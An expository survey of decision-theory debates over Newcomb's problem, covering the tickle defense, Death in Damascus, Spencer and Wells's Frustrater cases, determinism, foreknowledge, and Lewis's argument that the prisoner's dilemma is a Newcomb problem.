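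### The tickle defense

EDT still has supporters, including Arif Ahmed, and they can defend one-boxing. In the early 1980s, Jeffrey and the philosopher Ellery Eells argued instead that EDT recommends two-boxing if the agent knows her own beliefs and desires.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the idea with an imaginary tickle. Suppose the agent feels a tickle in her left little finger if and only if the predictor has filled the opaque box. Once she has noticed whether the tickle is there, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. The probability that it is full is then the same given either act, so the expected payoffs under EDT are the same as under CDT, and two-boxing's is $1,000 higher.

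Eells argued that even without a real tickle, a sophisticated agent always has something as good, which he called a metatickle. Something in the agent must have allowed the predictor to forecast her choice. If she is rational, it can affect her choice only by giving her beliefs and desires that make one act look best. So if she knows her beliefs and desires, she already has all the evidence about the prediction that her act could provide. Nozick had noticed something similar when he conceded that a son who feels drawn to scholarship already has his bad news. In Jeffrey's version, the agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation. By then she practically knows what she will do, so she learns nothing further by doing it.

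This works only if the agent knows herself very well. Before she reflects, the probability that the box is full is 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing, a gap of 0.8. EDT favors two boxes only once the gap is below 0.001.

Skyrms argued that deliberation may stop before the agent settles on two-boxing. In his model, as Huttegger presents it, she becomes more confident that she will perform whichever act currently has the higher evidential value, and the gap between the two conditional probabilities shrinks toward zero as she approaches certainty about either act. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gap is 3.2*t*(1 − *t*), where *t* is her probability of taking both boxes. When she is evenly divided, the gap is 0.8 and one-boxing looks far better, so *t* falls. When *t* reaches about 0.0003, the gap is 0.001 and the two acts are tied. If *t* falls any further, two-boxing looks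 better and she moves back. She therefore stays nearly certain to take one box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". With these numbers, she becomes certain of taking both boxes only if she starts out more than 99.97% sure of it.

Eells replied with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to decide and so avoids lingering in indecision. Huttegger objects that this urgency isn't part of EDT. He instead lets the agent keep reflecting when the two acts are tied. As long as her choice is still evidence about the box, she has more to learn about her inclinations, and the gap keeps closing as she learns. She may lean toward one box at first, but the gap eventually falls below 0.001 and she turns toward two boxes. Huttegger shows that a broad class of such models ends with two-boxing.

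This repair assumes that reflection can uncover whatever the predictor relies on. Huttegger accepts that it sometimes can't. If an agent believes that the predictor knows things about how she decides that are hidden from her, her choice remains evidence about the box however long she deliberates. Huttegger says that such an agent does not see herself as acting with "integrity", because she thinks that something besides her beliefs, desires and decision rule affects what she does. This seems to describe Nozick's agent, whose predictor has measured the state of her brain.

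Lewis made a related reply in 1981. He granted that a Newcomb problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but thought that decision theory should also advise people who are not fully rational. Huttegger answers that every theory of rational choice idealizes, and that we should compare the best version of each. But CDT's advice does not depend on the agent having such self-knowledge. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, a causalist paper, says that CDT needs "no extra screening procedure" to avoid the counterexamples.

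Even a complete metatickle may not lead EDT to the right answer when neither act dominates. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* describes a woman who is nearly sure that there is no popcorn for sale, so it is rational for her not to go and buy some. But the manager is a reliable predictor who wants to sell as much popcorn and waste as little as possible, so her going would be evidence that there is some. Suppose that, after reflection, her choice is no longer evidence about whether there is popcorn. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, this doesn't guarantee that EDT will give the right answer, because its answer still depends on how likely she thinks popcorn is by then.

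### A causal model of the predictor

The argument from wealth and the tickle defense both raise the question of what the predictor responds to. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses structural equations, a standard tool in statistics, to make this an explicit part of the problem. Each equation determines one variable from its causes and some independent random factors. To find out what would happen under an intervention on a variable, the modeler replaces that variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

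For Newcomb's problem, let *A* be 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 if she takes one, and let *Y* be 1 if the predictor expected both and 0 if he expected one. Her payoff is

*U* = 1,000*A* + 1,000,000(1 − *Y*).

In this model EDT picks the act *a* with the highest E(*U* | *A* = *a*), the average payoff among agents who choose *a*. CDT picks the act with the highest E(*U*(*a*)), the average payoff if an intervention made everyone choose *a*. Because *A* does not appear in the equation for *Y*, intervening on the act does not change the prediction, and CDT again values two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing.

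Sjölander objects that philosophers often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. Sjölander takes the viewpoint of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow a given decision theory, perhaps through education, and compares the average payoffs that would result. If agents have correct models of their situation, and their theory affects their payoffs only through the act it recommends, CDT does at least as well as EDT on this measure.

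In Newcomb's problem, however, the theory people follow may also affect the prediction. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing when the population follows CDT rather than EDT. CDT gains $1,000 by taking the second box but loses $1,000,000 × Δ on average because the opaque box is empty more often, so it does better only if Δ is below 0.001. A predictor who uses only age, sex and education would not notice that the policy-maker had changed how people decide, so Δ would be zero and CDT would do better by $1,000. If he can tell which theory people follow from their eye movements or neural activity, and is right 90% of the time whichever theory it is, Δ is 0.8 and EDT does better by $799,000. Even if Δ were 0.01, EDT would do better by $9,000.

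A randomizing theory could do better than either in some versions of this model. For instance, if the predictor expected two-boxing only from people who were more likely than not to do it, people who took both boxes 49% of the time would average $1,000,490. Nozick's predictor prevents this by leaving the box empty for anyone he expects to randomize.

Sjölander also proposes a "personal decision theory", under which each agent maximizes a model of her own payoff instead of the population's average. This theory also recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, since setting *A* to 1 while holding *Y* fixed raises every agent's payoff by $1,000. Sjölander suspects that some authors already meant this by CDT, and it seems closer to the formulas of Gibbard, Harper and Lewis, which use the agent's own beliefs about her situation.

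The policy-maker's comparison supports the one-boxers' claim that following CDT can leave an agent worse off, and it shows how sensitive the predictor must be for that to happen. A two-boxer can accept all of this, because the policy-maker intervenes before the prediction and the agent chooses after it. A case for one-boxing based on this result needs a further argument that an agent in front of the boxes should choose as if she were still selecting a policy for the predictor to read.

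## Counterexamples to causal dominance, from 1978

In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the agent expects to do. Against some other predictors, its ranking of the acts reverses as she makes up her mind. Gibbard and Harper described the best-known case of this kind in the paper that set out their theory, published in 1978. Later cases have persuaded some two-boxers that the principle of causal dominance is false.

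### Death in Damascus

As Solomon (2025) tells the story in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, a man meets Death in the market at Damascus. Death is surprised to find him there and says they have an appointment the next day. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Weeks ago, Death predicted which city the man would be in and wrote it in his appointment book. Death will go to that city, and the man dies if he is there too and lives otherwise.

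Let survival be worth 100 and death 0, and suppose that Death predicts correctly 90% of the time. The entry is causally independent of the man's choice, so CDT uses his unconditional probabilities. If *p* is his probability of going to Aleppo, the book names Aleppo with probability 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), or 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The two acts then have these values:

- Flee to Aleppo: 100 × (0.9 − 0.8*p*) = 90 − 80*p*
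- Stay in Damascus: 100 × (0.1 + 0.8*p*) = 10 + 80*p*

If he is sure that he will flee, fleeing is worth 10 and staying is worth 90. If he is sure that he will stay, staying is worth 10 and fleeing is worth 90. Choosing either act is therefore evidence that the other would have been better. EDT assigns both acts a value of 10, so it favors neither.

Neither choice of city dominates the other, so the case doesn't refute causal dominance, but it shows that CDT's advice can depend on what the agent predicts he will do. Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, considers this a defect, because an act should not stop being permissible just because someone decides to perform it. But he thinks CDT is right about what each act would achieve. A man on the road to Aleppo should believe that his choice will probably kill him and that staying would have saved him.

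A choice is *ratifiable* if it still looks best by causal reasoning once the agent supposes she has made it. Only two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, because an agent who has settled on one box can see that taking both would bring her $1,000 more. In Death in Damascus, neither choice is ratifiable.

### Egan's cases and the reply from deliberation

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan described cases in which CDT can recommend an act that seems clearly wrong. In one, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. In another, a woman considers shooting an enemy. She believes that a brain lesion that makes people likely to shoot also ruins their aim, and missing would leave her worse off than not shooting.

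Suppose, with invented numbers, that pressing the button is worth 10 to Paul if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and that not pressing is worth 0. Suppose also that he has a 95% chance of being a psychopath if he presses and a 1% chance if he doesn't. While he expects not to press, pressing has a causal value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so under CDT he should press. Once he expects to press, its value is 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5, so under CDT he should not press.

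Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce have developed a reply on CDT's behalf. They hold that a rational agent does not act on the first calculation, because her own inclinations give her free evidence about the states. As Solomon sets out the procedure, she goes through these steps:

1. She calculates each act's causal value from her current probabilities.
2. She raises her probability of performing the act that comes out best.
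3. She revises her probabilities for the states to match.
4. She repeats this until nothing changes.

In Death in Damascus, the agent stops deliberating when she is evenly divided between the two acts and both are worth 50. She is then indifferent, as EDT implies she should be. With the invented numbers for the button, Paul stops when he gives himself about a 9% chance of pressing. The two acts are then tied, so CDT no longer recommends pressing, but it still permits it. Egan expected his readers to find pressing plainly irrational.

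Defenders of CDT disagree about how to understand the end of this process. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that versions ending in a "mixed" decision calculate expected utilities incorrectly in many of these cases, and he tentatively defends a proposal of Joyce's instead. Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, argues that Egan's objection fails if agents choose between intentions.

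Wolfgang Schwarz points out that deliberation may not always end safely. In his variant, Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but Death's sister kills anyone who ends up unsure what to do. The man should surely pick a city and take his 40% chance of survival. Yet neither city is ratifiable, and if he deliberates until he is evenly divided, the sister will kill him.

### Three Shells

One response to unstable cases is to make ratifiability a requirement. In its strictest form, the rule forbids every choice that is not ratifiable, which leaves the man in Damascus with nothing he may do. A milder form tells the agent to pick a ratifiable option whenever there is one. Spencer and Wells reject this too, using an example from Skyrms in which a reliable predictor has put money under three shells:

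| | Predictor expected J | Predictor expected K | Predictor expected L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take J | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| Take K | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| Take L | $0 | $10 | $9 |

If the agent settles on K, L looks $1 better, and vice versa. Only J still looks best once she has settled on it, so the rule requires her to take J and get about $1, when either of the others would probably have brought her $9. If she is confident that she won't take J, she also considers it by far the worst option. Spencer and Wells conclude that being ratifiable doesn't make an option more worth choosing.

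### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells's own cases add a safe option to a choice between two unstable ones. In the Frustrater, the agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The boxes contain $100 in total. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate her has put all $100 in B if he expected her to take A, and all of it in A if he expected her to take B. If he expected her to take the envelope, he has put $50 in each box.

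| | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B | Predictor expected the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

In each column, the amounts in A and B add up to $100. Whatever probabilities the agent gives the columns, the causal values of the two boxes also add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more. CDT therefore never recommends the $40 envelope. But if the predictor is right 90% of the time about people who take a box, nine out of ten of these people find it empty, and the average payoff for the whole group is at most $10.

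Spencer and Wells think the agent is rationally required to take the envelope. They also describe a case of this type with no deliberate predictor. A commuter can drive home by either of two highways or take the ferry. Each day, one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which is which varies. If commuters think alike, his choice of a highway is evidence that many others have chosen it too and that the other highway is therefore faster.

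Deliberation doesn't help CDT here. According to Solomon, leaning toward the envelope makes the boxes look better to an agent, so her probability of taking the envelope falls to zero. She ends up evenly divided between two boxes that she values at $50 each.

Solomon argues that people favor the envelope because they dislike risk. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted version of expected utility, an agent values an option by counting its worst outcome in full, then adding each possible improvement weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. Suppose the function squares the probability, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected her to take the envelope and a 25% chance for each box. Box A is then worth 0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25, which is less than the envelope's $40, so she can take the envelope without treating her choice as evidence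 of the prediction.

However, this works only while she is unsure what she will choose. If she gives the predictions of A and B equal probability, each box is worth more than $40 once she is more than about 77% confident that the predictor expected the envelope. Solomon accepts that a risk-averse version of CDT permits taking the envelope but does not always require it. In his view, anyone who wants a stronger verdict must rely on how people who take the boxes usually fare, and causal theorists have already rejected that kind of evidence in Newcomb's problem. Those who think this kind of risk aversion is irrational can dismiss the envelope's appeal.

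### The Semi-Frustrater

No box dominates the envelope, so the Frustrater is a problem for CDT's formula but not for causal dominance. Spencer and Wells's next case is a problem for both. The agent presses a white or a black button, with either hand, and receives the contents of the box of that color. One box holds $100 and the other is empty. The predictor put the money in the white box if she expected the agent to press black, and in the black box if she expected white. A right-handed press earns an extra $5. The predictor scans only half of the agent's brain, so she predicts the color correctly for 90% of right-handed presses but only 50% of left-handed ones.

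| | $100 in the white box | $100 in the black box |
|---|---|---|
| White button, right hand | $105 | $5 |
| White button, left hand | $100 | $0 |
| Black button, right hand | $5 | $105 |
| Black button, left hand | $0 | $100 |

The agent cannot affect where the money is. Whichever button she presses, using her right hand earns her $5 more wherever the money is, so each right-handed press causally dominates the left-handed press of the same button. If *w* is her probability that the money is in the white box, the causal value of pressing white is 100*w* + 5 with the right hand and 100*w* with the left. For black, the values are 100(1 − *w*) + 5 and 100(1 − *w*). A right-handed press therefore always has the highest causal value.

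The expected payoffs given each kind of press are very different:

- Right hand: 0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $105 = $15
- Left hand: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50

Spencer and Wells say that she must press with her left hand and may press either button, so rationality *requires* her to choose a causally dominated option. Solomon's reply cannot avoid this result, because Buchak's theory also ranks an option above any option that it dominates. At any level of risk aversion, pressing with her right hand is still worth $5 more than pressing with her left.

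Spencer and Wells give two reasons why poor average winnings count against right-handers but not against two-boxers. The first is that one-boxers usually choose in a room containing $1,001,000, while two-boxers usually choose in a room containing $1,000. In the Semi-Frustrater, every room offers exactly $105, so Spencer and Wells blame the right-handers' low winnings on their choices.

A defender of causal dominance can answer with the arithmetic that two-boxers use. A hundred right-handers collect $1,500 and would have collected $1,000 by pressing the same buttons with their left hands. A hundred left-handers collect $5,000 and would have collected $5,500 with their right hands. The left-handers are richer because they more often press the button for the full box, and the hand they use does not affect which box is full. So we cannot conclude that left-handers choose better just because the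 rooms are equal.

Spencer and Wells put more weight on the second difference, which is that no option in the Semi-Frustrater has the highest causal value once the agent has settled on it. If she decides to press white with her right hand, the money is 90% likely to be in the black box, so pressing white is worth $15 and pressing black with the same hand is worth $95. If she decides to press white with her left hand, doing so is worth $50, but pressing it with her right hand would be worth $55. An agent who tries to maximize causal value can therefore succeed only by accident. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, she can know both that she will take both boxes and that doing so maximizes causal value.

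### Eliminating an option and selecting one

Causal dominance is an elimination principle, because it rules out every option that another option dominates. It implies a weaker selection principle, which tells the agent to choose an option that dominates all the others, if there is one. The weaker principle is enough to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since the only alternative is taking one. The Semi-Frustrater is not a counterexample to the weaker principle, because pressing white with the right hand does not dominate pressing black.

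Spencer and Wells accept the selection principle for ideal agents, who know their own minds and everything that follows logically from what they believe. For other agents, they think even this principle can fail. A firefighter has worked out the value of entering a building by each of three doors, but she has lost her notes. She remembers that the middle door was worth 9 and that the others were worth 0 and 10, but not which was which, and people will die if she stops to work it out again. She should take the middle door even if the right-hand door dominates the other two, because she is in no position to know that it does.

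These cases lead Spencer and Wells to a new argument for two-boxing. Like the case for causal dominance, it appeals to what each act would in fact bring about, its actual value. An agent has *stable access* to actual value if she can know of some option that it has the highest actual value, and could still know this after supposing that she has chosen it. Their argument is:

1. If an agent can stably know that one option has the highest actual value, she is rationally required to choose it.
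2. In Newcomb's problem, she can stably know this about taking both boxes.
3. So she is rationally required to take both boxes.

The word "stably" matters. Suppose there are two boxes on the left and two on the right. On each side, one box is transparent and holds $9, and the other is opaque. A reliable predictor has put $10 in the opaque box on the side he expected the agent to avoid, and left the other opaque box empty. If she expects to take the left-hand $9, she can know that the opaque box on the right holds $10. But if she decides to take that box, she should expect to find it empty. Spencer and Wells think she should take one of the $9 boxes, even though she knows that a better option exists.

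In the Semi-Frustrater, a left-hander also knows that a better option exists, and she even knows which one, since using her right hand on the same button would bring $5 more. This is the best case for causal dominance, because nothing else about her situation seems relevant to which hand she should use on that button. Spencer and Wells reply that comparing two options doesn't tell her what to do when she cannot stably identify the best one overall. Their rule then gives no recommendation, and they leave what she should maximize to a further theory. EDT needs no further theory, since it recommends the left hand for the same reason that it recommends one box.

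A one-boxer can resist the new argument by denying that an agent would ideally maximize actual value. Ahmed suggested to Spencer and Wells that she would instead maximize the value she would expect if she knew every fact that her choice gives no evidence about. In the Frustrater, those facts don't include how much money is in each box, so the envelope is objectively best by this measure even if box A holds the $100. Spencer and Wells find this very hard to believe. But they also say that two-boxing is obviously the objectively best choice in Newcomb's problem, which a committed one-boxer is unlikely to grant.

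### Why the predictor must punish coins

All these verdicts assume that the agent cannot make a random choice that the predictor fails to foresee. In the Frustrater, an agent who chose between A and B by tossing a fair coin he could not predict would get $50 on average, more than she would get from the envelope. In the Semi-Frustrater, she would get $55 on average by letting the coin choose the button and pressing it with her right hand, compared with $50 for using her left. Spencer and Wells therefore stipulate in the Frustrater that the agent either cannot randomize or faces a severe penalty if she tries, and the Semi-Frustrater needs the same restriction. Nozick had restricted his agent in much the same way.

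Ahmed argued against CDT with a version of Death in Damascus in which a man can pay a small fee to choose his city by a coin toss that Death cannot predict. The toss gives him a 50% chance of survival, much better than he would otherwise have if Death is good at predicting people. But by causal reckoning at least one city always offers a 50% chance or better for free, so CDT never tells him to pay. *Dicing with death*, a commentary on the case, replies that deliberation leaves a man who follows CDT exactly undecided between the cities and certain not to toss the coin, so something other than deliberation has to break the tie. This helps him only if Death cannot predict the tie-breaker either.

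### When the past settles the choice

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, rejects the orthodox dominance principle on different grounds. He starts from another of Ahmed's cases, which needs no predictor. An agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything she does. She must either raise her arm or not, with these payoffs:

| | Past and laws rule out raising it | Past and laws do not rule it out |
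|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Do not raise arm | $1 | −$10 |

She cannot affect the past or the laws, and raising her arm is $9 better in each column. But if she raises it, the past and the laws did not rule that out, so she loses $1, and if she doesn't, they did rule it out, so she gains $1. The other two outcomes are impossible. Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep her arm down.

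Kment thinks an agent should hold fixed the facts that her decision does not affect, and evaluate each act on the assumption that those facts leave it possible. His restricted principle allows dominance reasoning only if the probabilities of the states stay the same when she makes this assumption about either act. In the arm-raising case, the assumption changes those probabilities completely.

In Newcomb's problem, the right choice then depends on what the agent believes about determinism. If she is certain that facts her choice doesn't affect settle what she will do, assuming that one-boxing is possible means assuming that she will do it. She should then use conditional probabilities and take one box. If she is certain that those facts leave both choices open, the assumption adds no information, and she should take both boxes. If she is unsure, she should weigh the two assessments. Nozick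 had made an exception for a predictor who is never wrong, but Kment holds that a fallible predictor can also justify one-boxing if determinism is true.

On this theory, a very small change in the agent's beliefs can greatly change the values of her options. Suppose she thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, and gradually comes to believe that the past makes one choice 99%, then 99.9%, then 99.99% likely. Throughout, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. When she becomes certain that the past fully determines her choice, the figures jump to $900,000 and $101,000. Kment replies that the values depend on probabilities that jump at the same point. This explains the jump, but it will not reassure someone who doubts that so small a change of opinion should matter so much.

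Joyce instead responds to such cases by arguing that an agent whose act is already determined has no real choice, so she should deliberate on the assumption that it is not determined. Kment objects with another bet, offered to an agent who is nearly certain that determinism is true. If it is true, betting on it wins $1,000,000 and betting against it loses $1,000,000. If it is false, betting on it wins nothing and betting against it wins $1. If the agent followed Joyce's advice, she would ignore the possibility she thinks almost certain and bet against determinism to win $1.

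Adam Elga uses cases like these to prove that, on plausible assumptions, no single way of supposing an act supports both betting on the laws one believes in and two-boxing when the million depends on those laws. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies that the agent's probabilities change as she deliberates, so she need not evaluate the two problems from the same starting point. Kment does not claim to have solved Egan's cases or those of Spencer and Wells.

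### Agents with foreknowledge

CDT also faces objections from cases in which the agent has information from the future. Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge of future events that is caused by those events, as when an accurate oracle reports what she has seen. Lewis thought such cases were much more problematic for decision theory than Newcomb's problem, but Gallow argues that they raise no new problem for CDT.

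In one case, an agent has a decorative sticker to put on either her own Christmas present or her sister's. One present contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The oracle says that the present with the sticker will turn out to contain the toy. CDT is indifferent about where she puts the sticker, because it cannot change what is inside. Gallow thinks that the temptation to put it on her own present comes from confusing control over what she may reasonably believe with control over the presents. If her sister were willing to pay $90 to place the sticker, anyone who could see inside the presents would think the sister was wasting her money.

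A second case seems worse for CDT. The agent can bet on a fair coin, winning $100 on heads and losing $50 on tails, and the oracle has told her that it will land tails. If CDT uses the coin's 50% chance of heads, betting is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, so it recommends a bet she knows she will lose. Gallow blames how the theory handles "would". The result of the toss is causally independent of whether she bets, so she should hold it fixed along with everything else she cannot affect, which makes betting worth −$50.

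In a third case, the agent chooses which of two coins to flip. The black coin lands heads two times in three, and if she flips it, she wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. The white coin lands tails two times in three, and she wins or loses nothing by flipping it. The oracle says that whichever coin she flips will land tails. If she flips black, she loses $90. If she flips white, the prophecy was about the white coin, and flipping black would have been worth $30 on average. If she flips black with probability *b*, the causal value of flipping black is −90*b* + 30(1 − *b*), or 30 − 120*b*. Under CDT, she should flip white if *b* is above one quarter and black if it is below. As in Death in Damascus, choosing either option makes the other look better.

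Gallow concludes that this is a new case of the old instability. He defends CDT's judgment of what each option would achieve, though not its changing advice, and recommends checking that judgment from the viewpoint of a better-informed friend. In the Semi-Frustrater, a friend who could see inside the boxes would tell the agent to press the button for the full box with her right hand, never her left. Spencer and Wells can accept that this is what she objectively ought to do, but they deny that it settles what is rational for her. She cannot see inside the boxes, and deciding to press with her right hand would be evidence that she had picked the wrong button.

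## The prisoner's dilemma against a predicted opponent, from 1979

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that versions of Newcomb's problem are common. When two prisoners think alike, he argued, each is playing against a predictor, namely the other prisoner. This was his reply to the objection some people make that frustraters, oracles and Death's appointment book are too unlike ordinary life to teach us anything.

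### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Lewis gives each prisoner a transparent box containing $1,000. Taking the money counts as testifying. If a prisoner leaves her thousand, she gets nothing for it, but the other prisoner receives $1,000,000 in an opaque box. (In terms of jail, each faces a long sentence followed by a short one. Testifying gets her out of the short sentence, and the other's silence gets her out of the long one.) The parts of the two problems then match up:

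| Newcomb's problem | Lewis's prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| The $1,000 in the transparent box | What a prisoner gains by defecting |
| The $1,000,000 in the opaque box | What she gains if the other cooperates |
| Taking one box | Cooperating |
| Taking both boxes | Defecting |
| The prediction | The other prisoner's choice |
| The predictor's reliability | The chance that the other chooses as she does |

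A prisoner gets $1,001,000 if only she defects, $1,000,000 if neither defects, $1,000 if both defect, and nothing if only the other defects. These are the four payoffs in Newcomb's problem. Defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever the other prisoner does, and she cannot affect the other's choice.

The remaining difference is that her million depends on a person's choice and not on a prediction. Lewis removes this difference in four steps:

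1. The prediction doesn't have to come first. What matters is that the agent cannot affect it, so it could come during her choice or afterwards.
2. Nobody has to make a prediction at all. A computer could run some process and trigger a machine that puts the money in the box. It is enough that the result of the process would justify a prediction.
3. Simulation is one such process. Someone could build a replica of the agent, put it in a replica of her situation and see whether it takes its thousand.
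4. The replica can be a poor one, and the easiest to find is another person in the same situation, such as the other prisoner.

The fourth step works because the break-even reliability is still 0.5005, so the other prisoner only needs to be a slightly better guide to the agent's choice than a coin toss.

Lewis thought that anyone who takes one box because one-boxers usually find the million should also cooperate with a like-minded partner, because people who do so usually find that their partner cooperates too. Anyone who takes both boxes should defect. Lewis himself would defect however alike the two prisoners were, even if they were certain to choose alike, because neither prisoner's choice would affect whether the other betrayed her. The parallel between the two problems favors neither side, but it makes the dispute harder to dismiss, since prisoner's dilemmas are, he wrote, "deplorably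 common in real life".

Leslie (1991) thinks Lewis failed to accept the force of his own points. Leslie imagines a universe whose two halves contain exact doubles. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he only has to throw a stone in his own, since his double must then throw one too. He calls this "quasi-causing", and grants that it is not true causation but thinks it just as good for getting things done. By the same reasoning, a prisoner who faces her exact double can ensure that her double cooperates by cooperating herself. Lewis would answer that the double's choice still does not depend on hers in the way that matters. Leslie's argument is also much weaker if the opponent matches the prisoner only nine times in ten, because her choice is then only evidence of what the opponent will do, not a guarantee.

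### How similar the players must be

Game theorists use four letters for the payoffs to a player in a prisoner's dilemma:

- *T* (temptation) is what she gets if she defects and the other cooperates.
- *R* (reward) is what each gets if both cooperate.
- *P* (punishment) is what each gets if both defect.
- *S* (the sucker's payoff) is what she gets if she cooperates and the other defects.

In every prisoner's dilemma, *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Let *r* be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as she does, given either choice. The conditional expected values are then:

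- Cooperate: *rR* + (1 − *r*)*S*
- Defect: *rP* + (1 − *r*)*T*

Cooperation has the higher value when

*rR* + (1 − *r*)*S* > *rP* + (1 − *r*)*T*

*r*(*R* − *P*) > (1 − *r*)(*T* − *S*)

*r* > (*T* − *S*) / ((*T* − *S*) + (*R* − *P*)).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 5 / (5 + 2) = 5/7, or about 71%. At a reliability of 90%, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. With Newcomb's payoffs, the same formula gives 1,001,000 / (1,001,000 + 999,000) = 0.5005.

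The threshold always lies between one half and one, because *T* − *S* is larger than *R* − *P* in every prisoner's dilemma. Its exact value depends on how much better mutual cooperation is than mutual defection. In *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, Badici (2023) gives an example in which the opaque box holds only $1,100 when full and the transparent box still holds $1,000, so the reliability has to exceed 95.45%.

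Under CDT, defecting has a higher value than cooperating whatever the agent expects to do, as two-boxing does over one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If she faces the opponent who predicts with 90% accuracy and is sure that she will cooperate, cooperating has a causal value of 2.7 and defecting 4.6. If she is sure that she will defect, cooperating has a value of 0.3 and defecting 1.4.

The formula assumes that the other player is equally likely to match her choice whether she cooperates or defects. If those two probabilities differ, only their average matters in Lewis's version, because defecting always adds $1,000. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting adds 2 if the other player cooperates and 1 if the other player defects, so she needs both probabilities. Suppose the other player always cooperates if she does, but defects only 40% of the time if she defects. Her expected payoff is 3 from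 cooperating and 3.4 from defecting, so EDT recommends defecting. Now suppose the other player cooperates only 40% of the time if she does, but always defects if she defects. Her expected payoff is 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so EDT recommends cooperating, even though the average probability of a match is 70% in both cases.

### Is every prisoner's dilemma a Newcomb problem?

Jordan Howard Sobel argued in 1985 that not every prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. As Badici explains, Sobel considered players who are nearly certain that they will choose alike. They may be psychological twins, whose choices are evidence about each other. But a player may also be nearly certain that she will defect and, on separate grounds, that the other will too. Then her choice is not evidence about the other's.

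Suppose each player has a 99% chance of defecting, independently of the other. They choose alike about 98% of the time. If the agent mistook this figure for *r*, she would value cooperating at 2.94 and defecting at 1.08. But if she cooperates, the other player still has only a 1% chance of cooperating, so cooperating is worth 0.03 and defecting 1.04. She should defect according to both EDT and CDT. An agent who thinks "she will almost certainly do what I do" therefore has to ask whether this would still be true if she herself chose differently.

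Badici accepts the example but doesn't think it refutes Lewis. For Lewis, another prisoner is a good replica because she reasons in a similar way, whereas Sobel's players need only make the same choice. Lewis also anticipated dilemmas in which the players are too unlike each other for the two theories to disagree. He thought even these could count as versions of Newcomb's problem, because the million still depends on something that the agent cannot affect and that might have been used to predict her choice.

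This defense succeeds by weakening Lewis's thesis. If the other player matches the agent's choice 60% of the time, then with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.8 and defecting 2.6, so EDT and dominance reasoning both favor defecting. Even if this counts as a Newcomb problem, it lacks the conflict between the two that made Newcomb's problem interesting. Sobel is right that a prisoner's dilemma does not by itself produce that conflict.

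José Luis Bermúdez made a more ambitious objection in 2013. He argued that a dilemma is a Newcomb problem only if the players are confident that they are similar enough to simulate each other. But players with that much confidence can't take seriously the two outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects. In his view, a genuine prisoner's dilemma requires the players to take all four outcomes seriously, so the confidence that makes the situation a Newcomb problem also stops it from being a prisoner's dilemma.

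Badici replies that Lewis never required a high degree of confidence. The figures used here support this reply, because the players choose differently one time in ten at a reliability of 90%, and two times in seven at the 5/7 threshold. Even near-certainty would not obviously help Bermúdez, since a nearly perfect predictor makes it almost impossible to take both boxes and find the million, and philosophers still call that Newcomb's problem.

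In later work, Bermúdez argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a problem of strategic choice, in which each player's best decision depends on what another decision-maker does for reasons of her own. He thinks Newcomb's predictor isn't a player, because the predictor has no preferences about the outcomes and merely responds to what the agent will do. Badici answers that the predictor could have acted otherwise and presumably prefers being right to being wrong. But preferring to be right does not give the predictor a prisoner's interests. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, argues that only some versions give the predictor suitable preferences. In these, the agent and the predictor both prefer a correctly predicted choice of one box to a correctly predicted choice of both.

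Lewis doesn't need such a predictor, because he was comparing the decision each prisoner faces with the decision of the person in front of the boxes. But Bermúdez has identified a real difference in the available evidence, which is that a prisoner can think about the other's reasons. As in Sobel's example, if she is convinced that rational people defect and that the other prisoner is rational, she can expect defection without treating her own choice as evidence.

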